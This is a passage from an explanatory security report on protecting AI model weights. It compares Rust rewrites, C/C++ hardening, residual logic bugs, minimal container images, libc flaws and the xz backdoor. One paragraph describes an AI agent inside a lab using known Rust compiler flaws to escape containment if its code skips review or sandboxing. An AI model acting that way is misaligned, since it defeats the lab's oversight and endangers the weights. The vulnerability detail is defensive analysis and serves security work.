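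Bun's Rust rewrite still relies heavily on programmers to handle memory correctly. *AI and Rust triggers*, a discussion on a FreeBSD forum, quotes a May 2026 count of 10,428 lines that open an unsafe block in about 732,000 lines of Rust, or about one in 70. Some unsafe code is unavoidable because Bun works closely with a large amount of C++, but a pattern-by-pattern translation also tends to keep the original's way of handling memory. A lab should check how much unsafe code a rewrite contains and how much of it an attacker can reach.

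Two groups have also used AI to rewrite curl, a C program and library that a huge number of other programs use to transfer data. One group reports spending $8,600. Stenberg, who leads the original project, counted 185,000 lines of C turned into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks (*Actual curl rewrites in rust*, 2026). During that time, the original project fixed more than 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the rewrites had none of those fixes.

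If the Rust version falls behind curl, each published fix for a logic bug in curl shows attackers where to look for the same bug in the Rust version. A lab that switches to a rewrite would therefore need to carry over every relevant fix quickly. Stenberg says curl averages about 11 changes a day. A team of AI agents could plausibly keep up with that, but the lab would have to keep paying for the work and checking it.

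Stenberg also doubts that Rust would help curl much. His team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and he judges that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17 per cent. He has reason to defend his own program, and the figure doesn't show whether those 14 were the most dangerous. But he knows the code very well, and his figure is far below the 70 per cent often quoted for C and C++. If all 81 were usable and an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of finding each one, removing 14 would lower the chance of a break-in from 56 to 49 per cent. Curl has had years of intensive testing, so a neglected C library might gain much more from a rewrite.

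### New flaws in Ubuntu's Rust tools

Coreutils are the basic commands of a Linux system, such as those that copy, move and delete files. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, long used the GNU project's C versions, but since Ubuntu 25.10 it has shipped a Rust reimplementation called uutils by default. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had the security firm Zellic audit the new tools.

Zellic found 113 issues in uutils coreutils, a Rust rewrite of standard Unix command-line tools, and 44 of them received CVE entries (Funk, 2026, *uutils coreutils CVEs*). The first round covered the most security-sensitive tools and produced 73 of the findings. Of these, Coopersmith (2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*) lists seven as critical, 11 as high impact, 29 as medium and 26 as low. Experienced programmers wrote the code. Neither Rust's compiler checks nor two common tools for checking Rust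 code caught any of the vulnerabilities (Endler, *44 CVEs in uutils*).

Some of the flaws were race conditions involving files. A program prepares a file, then acts on whatever has that file's name. If another user replaces the file in between, the program acts on the wrong one. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35355* (2026) describes such a flaw in the tool that installs files. Someone with an ordinary account could use it to make a privileged process overwrite system files. Rust's borrowing rules stop two parts of a program from interfering with each other's memory, but they don't apply to the file system, which every program on the machine shares.

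Canonical says most of the issues have been resolved, but it decided to keep the GNU versions of the copy, move and delete commands in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the race conditions. The GNU versions have been used for a long time, which may have given their developers more chances to find and fix problems like these. A rewrite based on a description of what a command does can miss precautions that exist only in the old code.

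The audit shows that a rewrite needs its own security review, even if skilled programmers wrote it and it compiles. The obvious place to start is wherever the program deals with things outside its own memory, such as files, permissions and other programs. The audit doesn't show that the Rust tools have more flaws than the GNU tools written in C. That comparison would require an equally thorough audit of the GNU tools, with the same skills and time.

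### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

DARPA funds work on automatic translation through its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), which supports both AI methods and older program analysis techniques. Intel's TRACTOR project, described in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), works on better AI translation and on large-scale tests of whether the Rust behaves the same as the C. *CRISP & CLEAR*, from the software company Galois, describes a similar combination. One tool uses symbolic analysis, a way of reasoning about a program without running it, to guide an AI rewrite. A second uses formal methods to check that the Rust behaves like the original, even when several parts of the program run at once.

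Translation was much less reliable when these efforts began. In May 2025, *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reported results on a benchmark of 100 C projects with hand-written Rust interfaces and tests. The best model, OpenAI's o1, translated 15 per cent of them correctly, or 37 per cent if it could repair its mistakes. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,653 C programs. In a controlled comparison on the same programs, repeated repair raised the success rate of the best model, GPT-4o, released in 2024, from 54 to 80 per cent. Some kinds of vulnerability in the C code survived in the Rust translations.

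Such translation systems used to fail on whole projects because changing the types in one function forces changes in every function that calls it. Bun's 16,000 compiler errors included such problems between its parts, and the agents fixed them overnight. For a program with good tests, getting a working translation is no longer the main obstacle, but someone still has to establish that it is secure and then maintain it.

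The Great Refactor, IFP's proposal, is mostly about that remaining work. It calls for $100 million over five years to translate 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030. It would target widely used libraries that are short of maintainers but have enough tests to check the translations. About 70 per cent of the money would go to expert staff, who would review translations, work with the libraries' maintainers and persuade Linux distributions to adopt the new versions.

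The budget comes to a dollar a line. At reported prices, translating Bun cost about 31 cents per line of the original code and rewriting curl cost about 5 cents, though neither figure includes much human labour. A dollar a line therefore looks realistic for translation, with some money left for review. Maintaining the libraries after the five years would cost extra.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that 70 per cent of vulnerabilities are memory errors, that fixing one costs $3,000, and that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of them at an average cost of $4.8 million. Avoiding a vulnerability would then save an average of $27,000 ($3,000 plus 0.5 per cent of $4.8 million). To save $2 billion, the project would have to avoid about 74,000 memory errors, which implies about 106,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, or roughly one per thousand lines of code.

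This is as high as Android's historical rate for memory errors alone, and many of the libraries are decades old. If they have 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities, as Google's figures for five-year-old code suggest, the savings drop to $270–590 million. If memory errors also make up only 17 per cent of the flaws, as in curl, the savings fall further to $67–145 million, and the project might not pay for itself. But one flaw in a shared library can cause incidents at many organisations, so $4.8 million may be far too low. The return depends largely on choosing libraries that still have many memory errors and that attackers can reach.

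IFP acknowledges that attackers would shift to other methods, that tests may miss differences between the old and new code, and that many organisations install updates late. An AI lab can install updates promptly on its own machines. It could also rewrite the libraries that matter most to its own cluster instead of waiting for a national programme.

### Hardening the C and C++ that remains

A lab can also leave a program in C or C++ and make its memory errors harder to exploit. This is much less disruptive than a rewrite because it keeps the existing code, including every precaution the developers have added.

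A hardened standard library can add bounds checks to existing C++ programs. These programs usually keep lists and text in the library's containers, which traditionally don't check whether a requested position exists. The hardened version adds this check and stops the program if the position is out of range. Developers mostly need to rebuild the program with the new setting. The check covers only access through the containers, so code that works directly with raw pointers stays exposed. The hardened library also does little about use after free.

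Hardware memory tagging covers more kinds of error, but it needs a processor that supports it. The processor gives each small block of memory a tag and puts a matching tag in the pointer to that block. When a program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and can stop the program if they differ. Freeing a block changes its tag, so an old pointer to it usually no longer matches. Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so a stray pointer has roughly a one in 16 chance of matching by accident and going undetected.

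Hardening adds overhead for as long as the program runs. Google reports that protections such as stack canaries can slow programs and increase memory use, sometimes so much that developers can't deploy them. Sandboxes can add even more overhead, as the slow QR code generator showed. Rust avoids some of this overhead. Android's developers saved several megabytes of memory by running their Rust code for ultra-wideband radio inside an existing process, because C++ code would have needed more isolation.

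Hardening also protects Rust programs when their unsafe code fails. Android's one potential memory vulnerability in Rust was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Android's hardened allocator, Scudo, puts inaccessible regions called guard pages around large blocks of memory. According to Vander Stoep, these made the overflow impossible to exploit and caused a visible crash, which helped developers find the bug. Google now wants every manufacturer of Android phones to use Scudo.

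Safe Rust code keeps out the errors its rules cover, even if an attacker finds flaws easily and searches it many times. A hardened C++ container does the same for the accesses it checks, but the rest of the program may contain another memory error that avoids the check. An attacker who keeps trying may eventually match a memory tag by chance, although the failed attempts cause crashes that a security team can notice. A lab can harden millions of lines quickly, so it could harden all its C and C++ first and save rewrites for small, exposed components such as parsers.

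We can't tell from Android how much each approach contributed, because Google introduced both over the same years. A direct test would be to harden one copy of a C library, rewrite another in Rust, and give the same automated attacker equal time with each. Giflib would suit this test well because it is small and both versions are public.

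## Which vulnerabilities remain in memory-safe code?

A program in a memory-safe language can still have four kinds of vulnerability. Memory errors can still occur in unsafe code and in the C libraries that the program calls. The compiler and standard library, which have to uphold the language's rules, also contain bugs. Those rules don't prevent logic bugs, and some inputs can make the program crash. The four kinds differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker who wants model weights.

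| Flaw | What it could give an attacker who wants weights |
|---|---|
| Memory error in unsafe code or a C library | Control of the program, or a copy of what is in its memory |
| Mistake in the compiler or standard library | The same, but usually only if the attacker can supply source code or the program happens to use the faulty function |
| Logic bug | Anything the program itself may do, such as opening a checkpoint, and sometimes full control of the machine |
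| Crash | No weights, but an interrupted service, which matters most if the service was one of the lab's defences |

### Unsafe code and the border with C

Most unsafe Rust calls code in another language, usually C or C++, according to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. The Foundation thinks attackers probably can't exploit most of it, but the compiler can't check what that other code does with memory. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found errors where Rust and foreign code interact in 37 libraries. Three of the bugs were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day, and one was in a library that the Rust Project maintains. Many of the bugs broke Rust's rules about which references may point to the same memory. A newer version of those rules is more permissive, so some of these bugs may be harmless.

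Mixing languages can also undo protections that each side had on its own. *Cross-Language Attacks* (Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi, 2022) studies programs that combine Rust with C hardened by control-flow integrity, which checks that a program only jumps to places its programmers intended. Rust code often goes without this check, because safe Rust should stop anyone from corrupting the addresses it jumps to. A memory error in the C code can corrupt them anyway, so an attack that neither language would allow by itself may succeed in the combined program. The researchers analysed Firefox and concluded that moving gradually to a safe language can harm security if developers aren't extremely careful.

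Mergendahl and colleagues' warning that adding Rust can weaken a C program's defenses applies mainly to C code that already has strong control-flow protection. If a lab's C code has none, adding Rust removes no protection. A lab that does harden its C code can give the Rust code the same protection or run the C code in a separate process. Go programs also need to be checked for C code, because Go's build tools can include it without warning, according to Mergendahl and colleagues. Much cluster-management software, including Kubernetes, is written in Go.

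Even an inference server written in Rust would call GPU libraries in C and C++, so the border between safe and unsafe code is right next to the weights. This border is also sensitive in virtual machine monitors, which keep the virtual machines on one computer apart. The memory error that Mythos Preview found in unsafe code was in one of these monitors.

Unsafe blocks at least show reviewers where to start. Reviewers can then use Miri, which runs Rust code in an interpreter and reports when the code breaks the language's rules. *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* recommends Miri for filtering out false reports from AI searches. However, Miri mostly can't follow a program into C code, so it is least useful at the boundary between Rust and C, where most unsafe code is. Reviewers also have to look beyond the unsafe block, because its safety may depend on a number that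 safe code calculated elsewhere.

### Mistakes in the standard library and compiler

Rust's standard library contains a lot of unsafe code so that ordinary programs don't have to. FORGE Lab, a Microsoft research group, searched the library with Hyenas, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In some of the cases that Bae reported in November 2026, a program with no unsafe code of its own could cause a memory error. Bae traces the errors to three kinds of misplaced trust:

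- Trusting code not to panic. A panic is Rust's orderly way of stopping after a failure, and the program normally cleans up its data as it stops. If unsafe code had left that data half changed, the cleanup can misuse memory.
- Trusting user-provided code to be correct. A library function may call code that its user supplies, such as a rule for comparing two items. A faulty rule should only produce a wrong result, but it can cause a memory error if unsafe code depended on it.
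- Trusting the underlying system. The library's programmers assumed that the operating system would behave in a certain way, and unsafe code relied on it.

The first two patterns are familiar, but Bae thinks they are still hard to avoid. Bae helped build an earlier tool, Rudra, which found 264 memory errors across 43,000 Rust packages, including two in the standard library, according to Georgia Tech. The library still had errors after specialists searched it, which suggests that a lab shouldn't rely too heavily on one clean scan.

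Bae nevertheless argues that Rust's high bar is "worth keeping". Rust developers treat a library as faulty if any safe program, however contrived, could use it to cause a memory error. In C, the same misuse would usually count as the caller's mistake. Kobzol (2026) warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that comparisons of CVE counts overlook this difference. Some Rust CVEs therefore describe errors that no real program has encountered. Outsiders who can only send data to a lab's server don't choose how its programmers use the standard library, so they would be unable to exploit many such flaws.

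If attackers can reach a vulnerability in Rust's standard library, the lab has to rebuild each affected program to fix it. Updating a shared file isn't enough, because Rust programs normally carry their own copy of the library.

The compiler is harder to get right because its checks must hold for every program anyone might write. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) describes a test of those checks in which Claude tried to prove that safe Rust's guarantees hold. The places where the proof failed revealed several dozen flaws. One let a five-line program with no unsafe code read memory it had already freed. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers traced this flaw to a change made in April 2019. It was still open on 3 December, along with about 178 similar issues.

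Anthropic describes these findings as bugs, not as security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. The Rust project took a similar view of a separate 11-year-old compiler flaw that became public in October and also let safe code read freed memory. Owen (2026) says in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the project rated the flaw high priority but not critical, because exploiting it takes deliberately malicious source code and nobody had come across it by accident in all that time.

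An AI agent working inside a lab can write a server's source code, unlike an attacker who can only send requests to the finished server. If the lab lets the agent's Rust code skip review or run without a sandbox because the code contains no unsafe blocks, the lab is relying on the compiler to contain a possible attacker. That is a bad idea because the compiler has known flaws.

Rust also depends on LLVM, the software that turns a checked program into machine code. In *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, Lebar (2026) describes spending more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM. They included miscompiles, in which the compiler turns correct source code into an incorrect program. A miscompile could in principle introduce a memory error that no source review would find. Many C and C++ programs are also compiled with LLVM, so this is no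 reason to prefer those languages.

### A flawed safety checker in Linux

Attackers can directly target one safety checker in Linux, the eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, and the verifier first checks that they can't misuse the kernel's memory. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Anthropic's proof method found more than 100 mistakes in the verifier. At least one was a real vulnerability. Since 2020 the verifier had applied a rule about pointers where it didn't hold, so it approved some dangerous memory reads, which someone with an ordinary account could use to gain higher privileges. The kernel's developers have fixed that flaw and have been working through the other reports.

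The verifier's bug was a logic error, but it led to a memory error in a program that the verifier had accepted. A faithful Rust translation of the verifier would have had the same bug. The simplest protection for a training cluster is to let very few accounts load eBPF programs. Many Linux distributions already restrict this to administrators.

### Why logic bugs are hard to find

A logic bug usually produces a wrong answer that looks normal, so a testing tool can't recognise it without a description of what the program is supposed to do. Compilers have the same limitation. Matsakis (2026) argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that a type system, the set of rules by which a compiler checks a program, can rule out certain bugs but can't show that the program is correct.

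Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, thinks the language suits AI agents well because its rules keep them on track. But Matsakis also describes agents whose code passes the first few tests and then fails badly because the agent misunderstood the intended logic. Meta's engineers wrote twice as much Rust in part of 2026 as in the previous nine years combined, according to a colleague whom Matsakis quotes. If agents wrote much of that code, it could contain many logic bugs but very few memory errors.

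Anthropic's study compared four ways of using a model to find logic bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses where it might break one of its own rules and tests the guess.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model argues step by step that the code obeys its rules. A step that fails points to a possible bug.
- In fuzzing, a conventional fuzzer does the searching, with help from the model.
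- In symbolic execution, an analysis engine works out which inputs would send the program down each path, again with the model's help.

The benchmark had 21 bugs that developers had already fixed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png (an image library in Rust), three in the compression library zstd and one in Brotli, another compression library. Claude Mythos 5 received the unfixed code and tried each bug three times with each method. A trial succeeded if the model produced an input on which the unfixed and fixed versions gave different results. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code broke.

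| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 of 21 |

The two methods that rely mostly on reading and reasoning did far better than the two built around traditional tools. The model found even the 13 bugs in the symbolic execution row by reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. An automated attacker therefore doesn't need specialized tools to look for logic bugs.

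Newer models are also much better at finding these bugs. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the set is small and Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs. But memory can't explain all the results, because the models found another 316 bugs in the old versions of these programs, and 127 of them were not yet known or fixed.

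### What logic bugs let an attacker do

The study's macOS flaw was a logic bug in a helper program that runs with full administrator rights. The bug let any user of the machine change who owned system files and then take complete control. Apple's latest hardware protections for memory didn't help, because the attack involved no memory error.

Another flaw was in Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips. Caliptra checked a piece of firmware before loading it, but an attacker who had compromised another part of the chip could have replaced the firmware between the two steps. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw. It was in the kind of specialised hardware where RAND wants labs at SL4 to put their most important protections.

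Ubuntu's Rust command-line tools had similar problems. According to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, the worst of the 44 CVEs was in the tool that confines a program to one part of the file system, and it let a local attacker run code with full administrator rights. The tool that changes file permissions could report success after failing on some of the files. A lab's script might then treat a folder of checkpoints as private when other users could still access part of it.

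A missing permission check on a checkpoint can let a thief copy the weights without running any code on the machine that holds them. Defences that check for injected code or corrupted memory would not detect this, though a limit on outgoing data would still slow the copying.

### How many of the remaining flaws are only crashes?

A panic in safe Rust stops the program where the same bug might otherwise have let an attacker steal data. An attacker might still halt a training run or take a chatbot offline, and the lab would lose time and money but not its weights. A crash is more serious in a program that monitors for intruders or limits outgoing data, so such a program should block traffic when it fails.

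*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), posted in August to oss-security, a mailing list about open-source vulnerabilities, reports the results of an AI-assisted audit of popular Rust libraries and some larger programs that use them. The results included crashes. The audit confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one against the real code. Maintainers received 71 reports and had resolved 33 by the date of the post. Six of the findings were in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, three in software for displaying text, and two in Chromium's image-processing code.

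Among the 63 findings, Sergei G lists panics, inputs that make a program extremely slow, numbers truncated before they reach unsafe code, violations of Rust's safety rules, and ordinary logic bugs. He doesn't give a count for each kind, so readers can't tell how many are crashes and how many are exploitable flaws. Reproducing a bug confirms that it is real but not that an attacker could use it to take control.

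Sergei G warns that a flaw once dismissed as having no known exploit can now often be turned into a working demonstration quickly and cheaply. A lab can still treat a panic in safe Rust differently from a crash in C. The panic stops the program before the bad memory access, so a more skilled attacker gains nothing more from it. A crash in C may mean that the bad access has already happened, and a more skilled attacker might use it to take control of the program. A number truncated on its way into unsafe code belongs in the same category as the C crash until someone shows otherwise.

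Several of the flaws were in libraries two or three layers below the program a user sees. A fix to one of these libraries doesn't reach the program until the maintainer of each library in between publishes a new version and the program's developers adopt it. A lab that builds its own programs can shorten this wait by updating the flawed library itself, if it knows which of its programs contain that library.

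### Will attackers simply switch to logic bugs?

Memory errors make up only about a third of the vulnerabilities that attackers have recently been caught exploiting. Anthropic's results also suggest that AI is making logic bugs easier to find. Attackers will probably spend more of their effort on logic bugs as memory errors become scarcer.

Attackers who switch to logic bugs may regain only part of what they lost. In the earlier example of a program with 100 usable flaws, removing the 70 memory errors cut the chance of a break-in from 63 to 26 per cent for an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of finding each flaw. The attacker may have been searching for the two kinds of flaw separately, and can now put the saved effort into finding logic bugs. If that doubles the chance of finding each one to 2 per cent, the chance of a break-in rises to 45 per cent, which cancels about half of the benefit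 of removing the memory errors.

A more optimistic view is that the flaws left in memory-safe code are rarer, easier to locate and harder to turn into control of a machine. The first two claims are well supported for memory errors. *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* puts the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities at about a thousandth of C++'s, in line with Android's experience, and most of those that remain involve unsafe code. The audit of Ubuntu's Rust tools found no buffer overflows or uses of freed memory, while corrode lists nine memory errors that the GNU project fixed in its C versions between 2021 and 2026. The Rust tools may still contain memory errors that the auditors missed.

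The claim about control is weaker. A panic in safe Rust gives an attacker no control, but a memory error in unsafe Rust can be as dangerous as one in C. In a program that mixes the two languages, such an error may also bypass the protections on the C code. Unsafe code is hardest to avoid in GPU libraries and virtual machine monitors, which are also close to the model weights.

None of the three claims applies to logic bugs. Rust gives no general guarantee against them, no keyword marks where they are, and the worst ones give an attacker administrator rights without the difficult work of a memory exploit. They can even be easier to introduce in Rust. According to corrode, Rust's most convenient file functions look up a file by name each time, which makes it easy to introduce race conditions like those in Ubuntu's tools, while C programmers more naturally keep a handle to the file they opened.

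Attackers can also tamper with a package that a program depends on, which doesn't require a flaw in the program's own code and works even if that code is memory-safe. On 20 August 2026, Rust's security team found that someone had published a malicious version of arrayref, a widely used Rust package. *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026) reports that this version pulled in a second package, which downloaded malware while a developer's machine was building the program. The attacker had probably compromised the package author's computer or login.

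Defenders have one advantage in finding logic bugs, because they can write down what their software is supposed to do. When the model was told which rule a program had broken, it found all 21 bugs using informal proofs, up from eight. An attacker would usually have to infer the rules from the code. RAND wants all access to the weights to pass through one interface, which is small enough for a lab to specify fully, including who may call each function and how much data the function may return in a day. Every time the code changes, the lab could then have a model try to prove that it still follows each rule.

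## Do minimal images, static binaries and less libc code help?

Most programs run alongside a lot of software they never use. Minimal images, static binaries and smaller C libraries remove much of it, so scanners report far fewer known vulnerabilities. The chance of a break-in falls by less, because many of the removed flaws are in code an outsider can't reach. Leaving software out can still matter a lot. In the xz backdoor of 2024, attackers tried to get into Linux machines through a compression library that the SSH server, which handles remote logins, didn't need.

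### One service packaged three ways

Suppose a lab has written a small network service that tells other programs where to find a checkpoint. The lab can copy the service onto an image of a full Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu. It can use a "distroless" image, which Google builds from a few Debian files and which has no shell or package manager. Or it can build the service as a static binary and put that one file in an empty image.

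| | Full Linux image | Distroless image with glibc | Static binary in an empty image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and package manager | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Shared libraries | Many | glibc, OpenSSL and little else | None |
| Loader that finds shared libraries at start-up | Yes | Yes | No |
| What a scanner reports | Often hundreds of known flaws | Flaws in the few packages present | Nothing, or flaws in components that the binary lists |
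| Tools an intruder finds | Shell, package manager, often programs that run with administrator rights | Almost none | None |

According to Dash0, which sells monitoring software, the smallest distroless image contains just enough to run a static binary. Another variant adds glibc and OpenSSL, and a third adds support libraries for C++. None of them includes a shell, a package manager or the download tools curl and wget.

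In all three cases, an intruder who takes over the service gets whatever the service has, including its memory, keys and network connections. The intruder can also send requests to the host machine's kernel, which isn't part of any image.

An empty image lacks files that a network service may need, such as certificates to verify other servers' identities. iximiuz Labs' *What's Inside Distroless Container Images* suggests the smallest distroless image as a simple fix for most such problems. That image contains only data files and one time-zone tool, and the scanner Trivy found no CVEs in it.

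Ordinary images do much worse. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports a scan of 52,895 of the most heavily used images on Docker Hub, a public registry. The scan found known vulnerabilities in 96.3 per cent of them and critical ones in 93.4 per cent. The median image had 885 findings, though a flaw could be counted up to three times, once for each scanner that reported it. Popular images were no safer than less popular ones.

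All three scanners agreed on only 2.7 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities, and 66.8 per cent were reported by only one. A lab that switches scanners could therefore see its vulnerability count change a lot without changing any software.

A scanner can also report zero vulnerabilities when some exist. Scanners mostly work from package lists, file hashes and settings, according to *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security. A static C program normally comes with no package list, so a scanner may miss an old copy of a library inside it. The survey describes a test on Java applications in which three scanners detected 13, 36 and 65 per cent of the vulnerabilities in application packages. Go programs are easier to scan because Go's build tools put a list of components inside each program.

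Some flaws never get a CVE entry for a scanner to match. Chainguard, which sells minimal images, says it has collected more than 40,000 AI-generated findings in its article for The Hacker News, *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). For its first batch of about 50 disclosures, it chose flaws that developers had fixed in their current versions without filing a CVE. Many organisations still run older versions that contain those flaws.

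### How a program gets its library code

A static build does most of the work before the program reaches the machine:

1. The compiler turns each source file into machine code, leaving gaps where the code calls functions from elsewhere.
2. The linker finds those functions in the libraries, copies in the parts the program needs and fills the gaps.
3. When someone starts the program, the kernel loads that one file and runs it.

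A dynamic build leaves part of this until the program starts:

1. The linker records the names of the libraries and functions that the program needs, without copying them.
2. At start-up, the kernel loads the program together with the dynamic loader, which is normally part of libc.
3. The loader searches the machine for each library on the list, then for the libraries that those libraries need, and maps them all into memory.
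4. The loader fills in the addresses of the functions, some of them only when the program first calls them.
5. The libraries run any start-up code of their own, and then the program begins.

Dynamic linking loads whole libraries, even if the program uses only one function from each. Each library can run code inside the program and can bring in other libraries that the developers never chose.

Static linking leaves out much of this code. Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, tested a tool that builds a static binary and drops library functions the program can't call. The binaries averaged 22 per cent of the combined size of the original program and its shared libraries for ten simple programs, and 47 per cent for five programs of medium complexity.

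One drawback is that traditional static binaries load at a fixed address, so their code is in a predictable place. Current compilers can build static binaries that load at a random address, and a lab should turn this option on to keep a protection that dynamic binaries usually have.

### What libc does besides calling the kernel

A program asks the kernel to do things, such as opening a file or sending data, through system calls. Much of libc consists of thin functions that make these calls. The rest does substantial work inside the program:

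- Name lookup turns a name such as a server's hostname into a network address, often by asking another machine and reading its reply.
- Character conversion, through a function called `iconv`, translates text between encodings, some of them decades old.
- Memory allocation hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. A careful allocator can also make the program's own memory errors harder to exploit.

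Name lookup and character conversion often handle data that an attacker can influence, so flaws in them are particularly dangerous.

A static program built with glibc may still load extra files while it runs, for name lookup and character conversion. The smaller library musl has these functions built in, so it suits static programs better. Go programs can run without either library on Linux, because Go has its own name lookup and makes system calls directly. Rust programs normally use glibc, so a checkpoint service rewritten in Rust would still depend on it unless the lab built the service with musl.

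### GHOST, Looney Tunables and the character converters

GHOST was a buffer overflow in glibc's older name lookup functions that dated from 2000. In a test described in *The GHOST Vulnerability* (2015), the security company Qualys took control of a Linux mail server by sending it an email, despite the protections of the time. Glibc's developers had fixed the flaw in May 2013 without recognising it as a security problem, so several long-term-support Linux distributions still lacked the fix when Qualys announced the flaw 20 months later.

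A program statically linked against the old glibc would have contained its own copy of the flawed code if it used those functions. Programs built with musl or Go would not have had the flaw, because neither uses glibc's lookup code.

Looney Tunables was a buffer overflow in glibc's dynamic loader, in the code that reads a setting for adjusting the library's behaviour. The loader is sensitive because it also runs for set-user-ID programs, which run with their owner's rights, usually the administrator's, no matter who starts them (Abbasi, 2023, *CVE-2023-4911*). Qualys used the flaw to gain full administrator rights from an ordinary account on default installations of Fedora, Ubuntu and Debian. Alpine Linux, which uses musl instead of glibc, was not vulnerable.

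Static linking with glibc might not have stopped the attack, because static glibc programs read the same setting when they start. An image with no set-user-ID programs would have been safer, since the attack needs one to gain any rights. Kapelinski and colleagues found set-user-ID or similar set-group-ID files, which an intruder could try to exploit, in 60 per cent of the images they studied.

The 2024 `iconv` flaw was a buffer overflow in converting text to one rarely used Chinese encoding. It let attackers run code through PHP websites, but only if the site let users choose the encoding, according to PHP's *Statement on glibc/iconv Vulnerability* (2024). Stein's *GLIBC Vulnerability on Servers Serving PHP* says that a system without that encoding was safe and recommends disabling it until a patch arrives. Glibc keeps most of its converters in separate files, so an image without those files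 would not have been vulnerable.

Another `iconv` flaw, from 2026, lets an attacker crash a program remotely through either of two old IBM encodings. SUSE, which makes a Linux distribution, says removing the two encodings avoids the flaw. In September, Ubuntu's *USN-8737-1* (2026) fixed hangs in two more converters, both for Japanese text. A service that reads and writes only UTF-8, the standard encoding today, needs none of these converters.

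Musl has had a similar flaw. Felker (2025), in *CVE-2025-26519*, reports that musl's converter for a Korean encoding could write out of bounds if an attacker chose the encoding and supplied the text. Programs that read web pages or email were most likely to be at risk.

| Flaw | Distroless image with glibc | Static glibc binary in an empty image | Static musl binary | Go program without C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
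| GHOST (2015) | Exposed if it uses the old lookup functions | The same | Safe | Safe |
| Looney Tunables (2023) | Safe, as there is no set-user-ID program | Safe for the same reason | Safe | Safe |
| glibc `iconv` (2024) | Depends on which converters are present | Safe, as the converter files are missing | Safe | Safe |
| musl `iconv` (2025) | Safe | Safe | Exposed if an attacker chooses the encoding | Safe |

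Musl's later flaws have been minor for a modern server. A sorting function can corrupt memory, but on a 64-bit machine only if the list has more than 34 trillion items (Felker, 2026, *CVE-2026-40200*). On a 32-bit machine, about seven million are enough. In *CVE-2026-6042* (2026), INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates a flaw that slows one character converter as low to medium severity.

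Glibc's developers, by contrast, published their fifteenth numbered advisory of 2026 in August. Glibc has many more functions and more researchers study it, so this doesn't prove that musl is safer line by line. Alpine-based images, which use musl, account for tens of billions of downloads, so attackers have good reason to search musl with AI. Musl's advantage is that it leaves out many features, and a small library is easier to search completely.

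Go's standard library has flaws too. Kapelinski and colleagues found three that each appeared in more than 12,000 images. Avoiding libc replaces old C code with newer code in a memory-safe language, which should mean fewer memory errors, but a lab still has to patch the newer code.

### How an unneeded library reached the SSH server

In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced the delay to xz, a widely used compression tool. Someone with permission to change the project had apparently hidden malicious code in two releases of its library, liblzma. The code interfered with how the SSH server checked logins, probably to let an attacker in.

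OpenSSH, the program behind most SSH servers, doesn't use the compression library liblzma. But Debian and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, which starts a Linux machine's services, when it was ready. They used systemd's library for this, which depended on liblzma, so the dynamic loader also loaded liblzma into the SSH server. The notification is a short text message that about ten lines of C can send without the library.

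In a reply to Freund, the developer known as Solar Designer (2024) counted 28 lines in the list of libraries that the SSH server loaded on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. A security-focused package for Rocky Linux had cut that to 13, partly by loading systemd's library in a separate process that exits after sending its message. Solar Designer thinks this change would have stopped the xz backdoor from working as built, though nobody had made it with xz in mind.

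The malicious library would still have been dangerous with this change. Other services use systemd's library and can run with full administrator rights, so the attackers might have used one of them to alter the SSH server's file on disk instead. The outcome also depended on luck, because Freund found the backdoor when it had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux.

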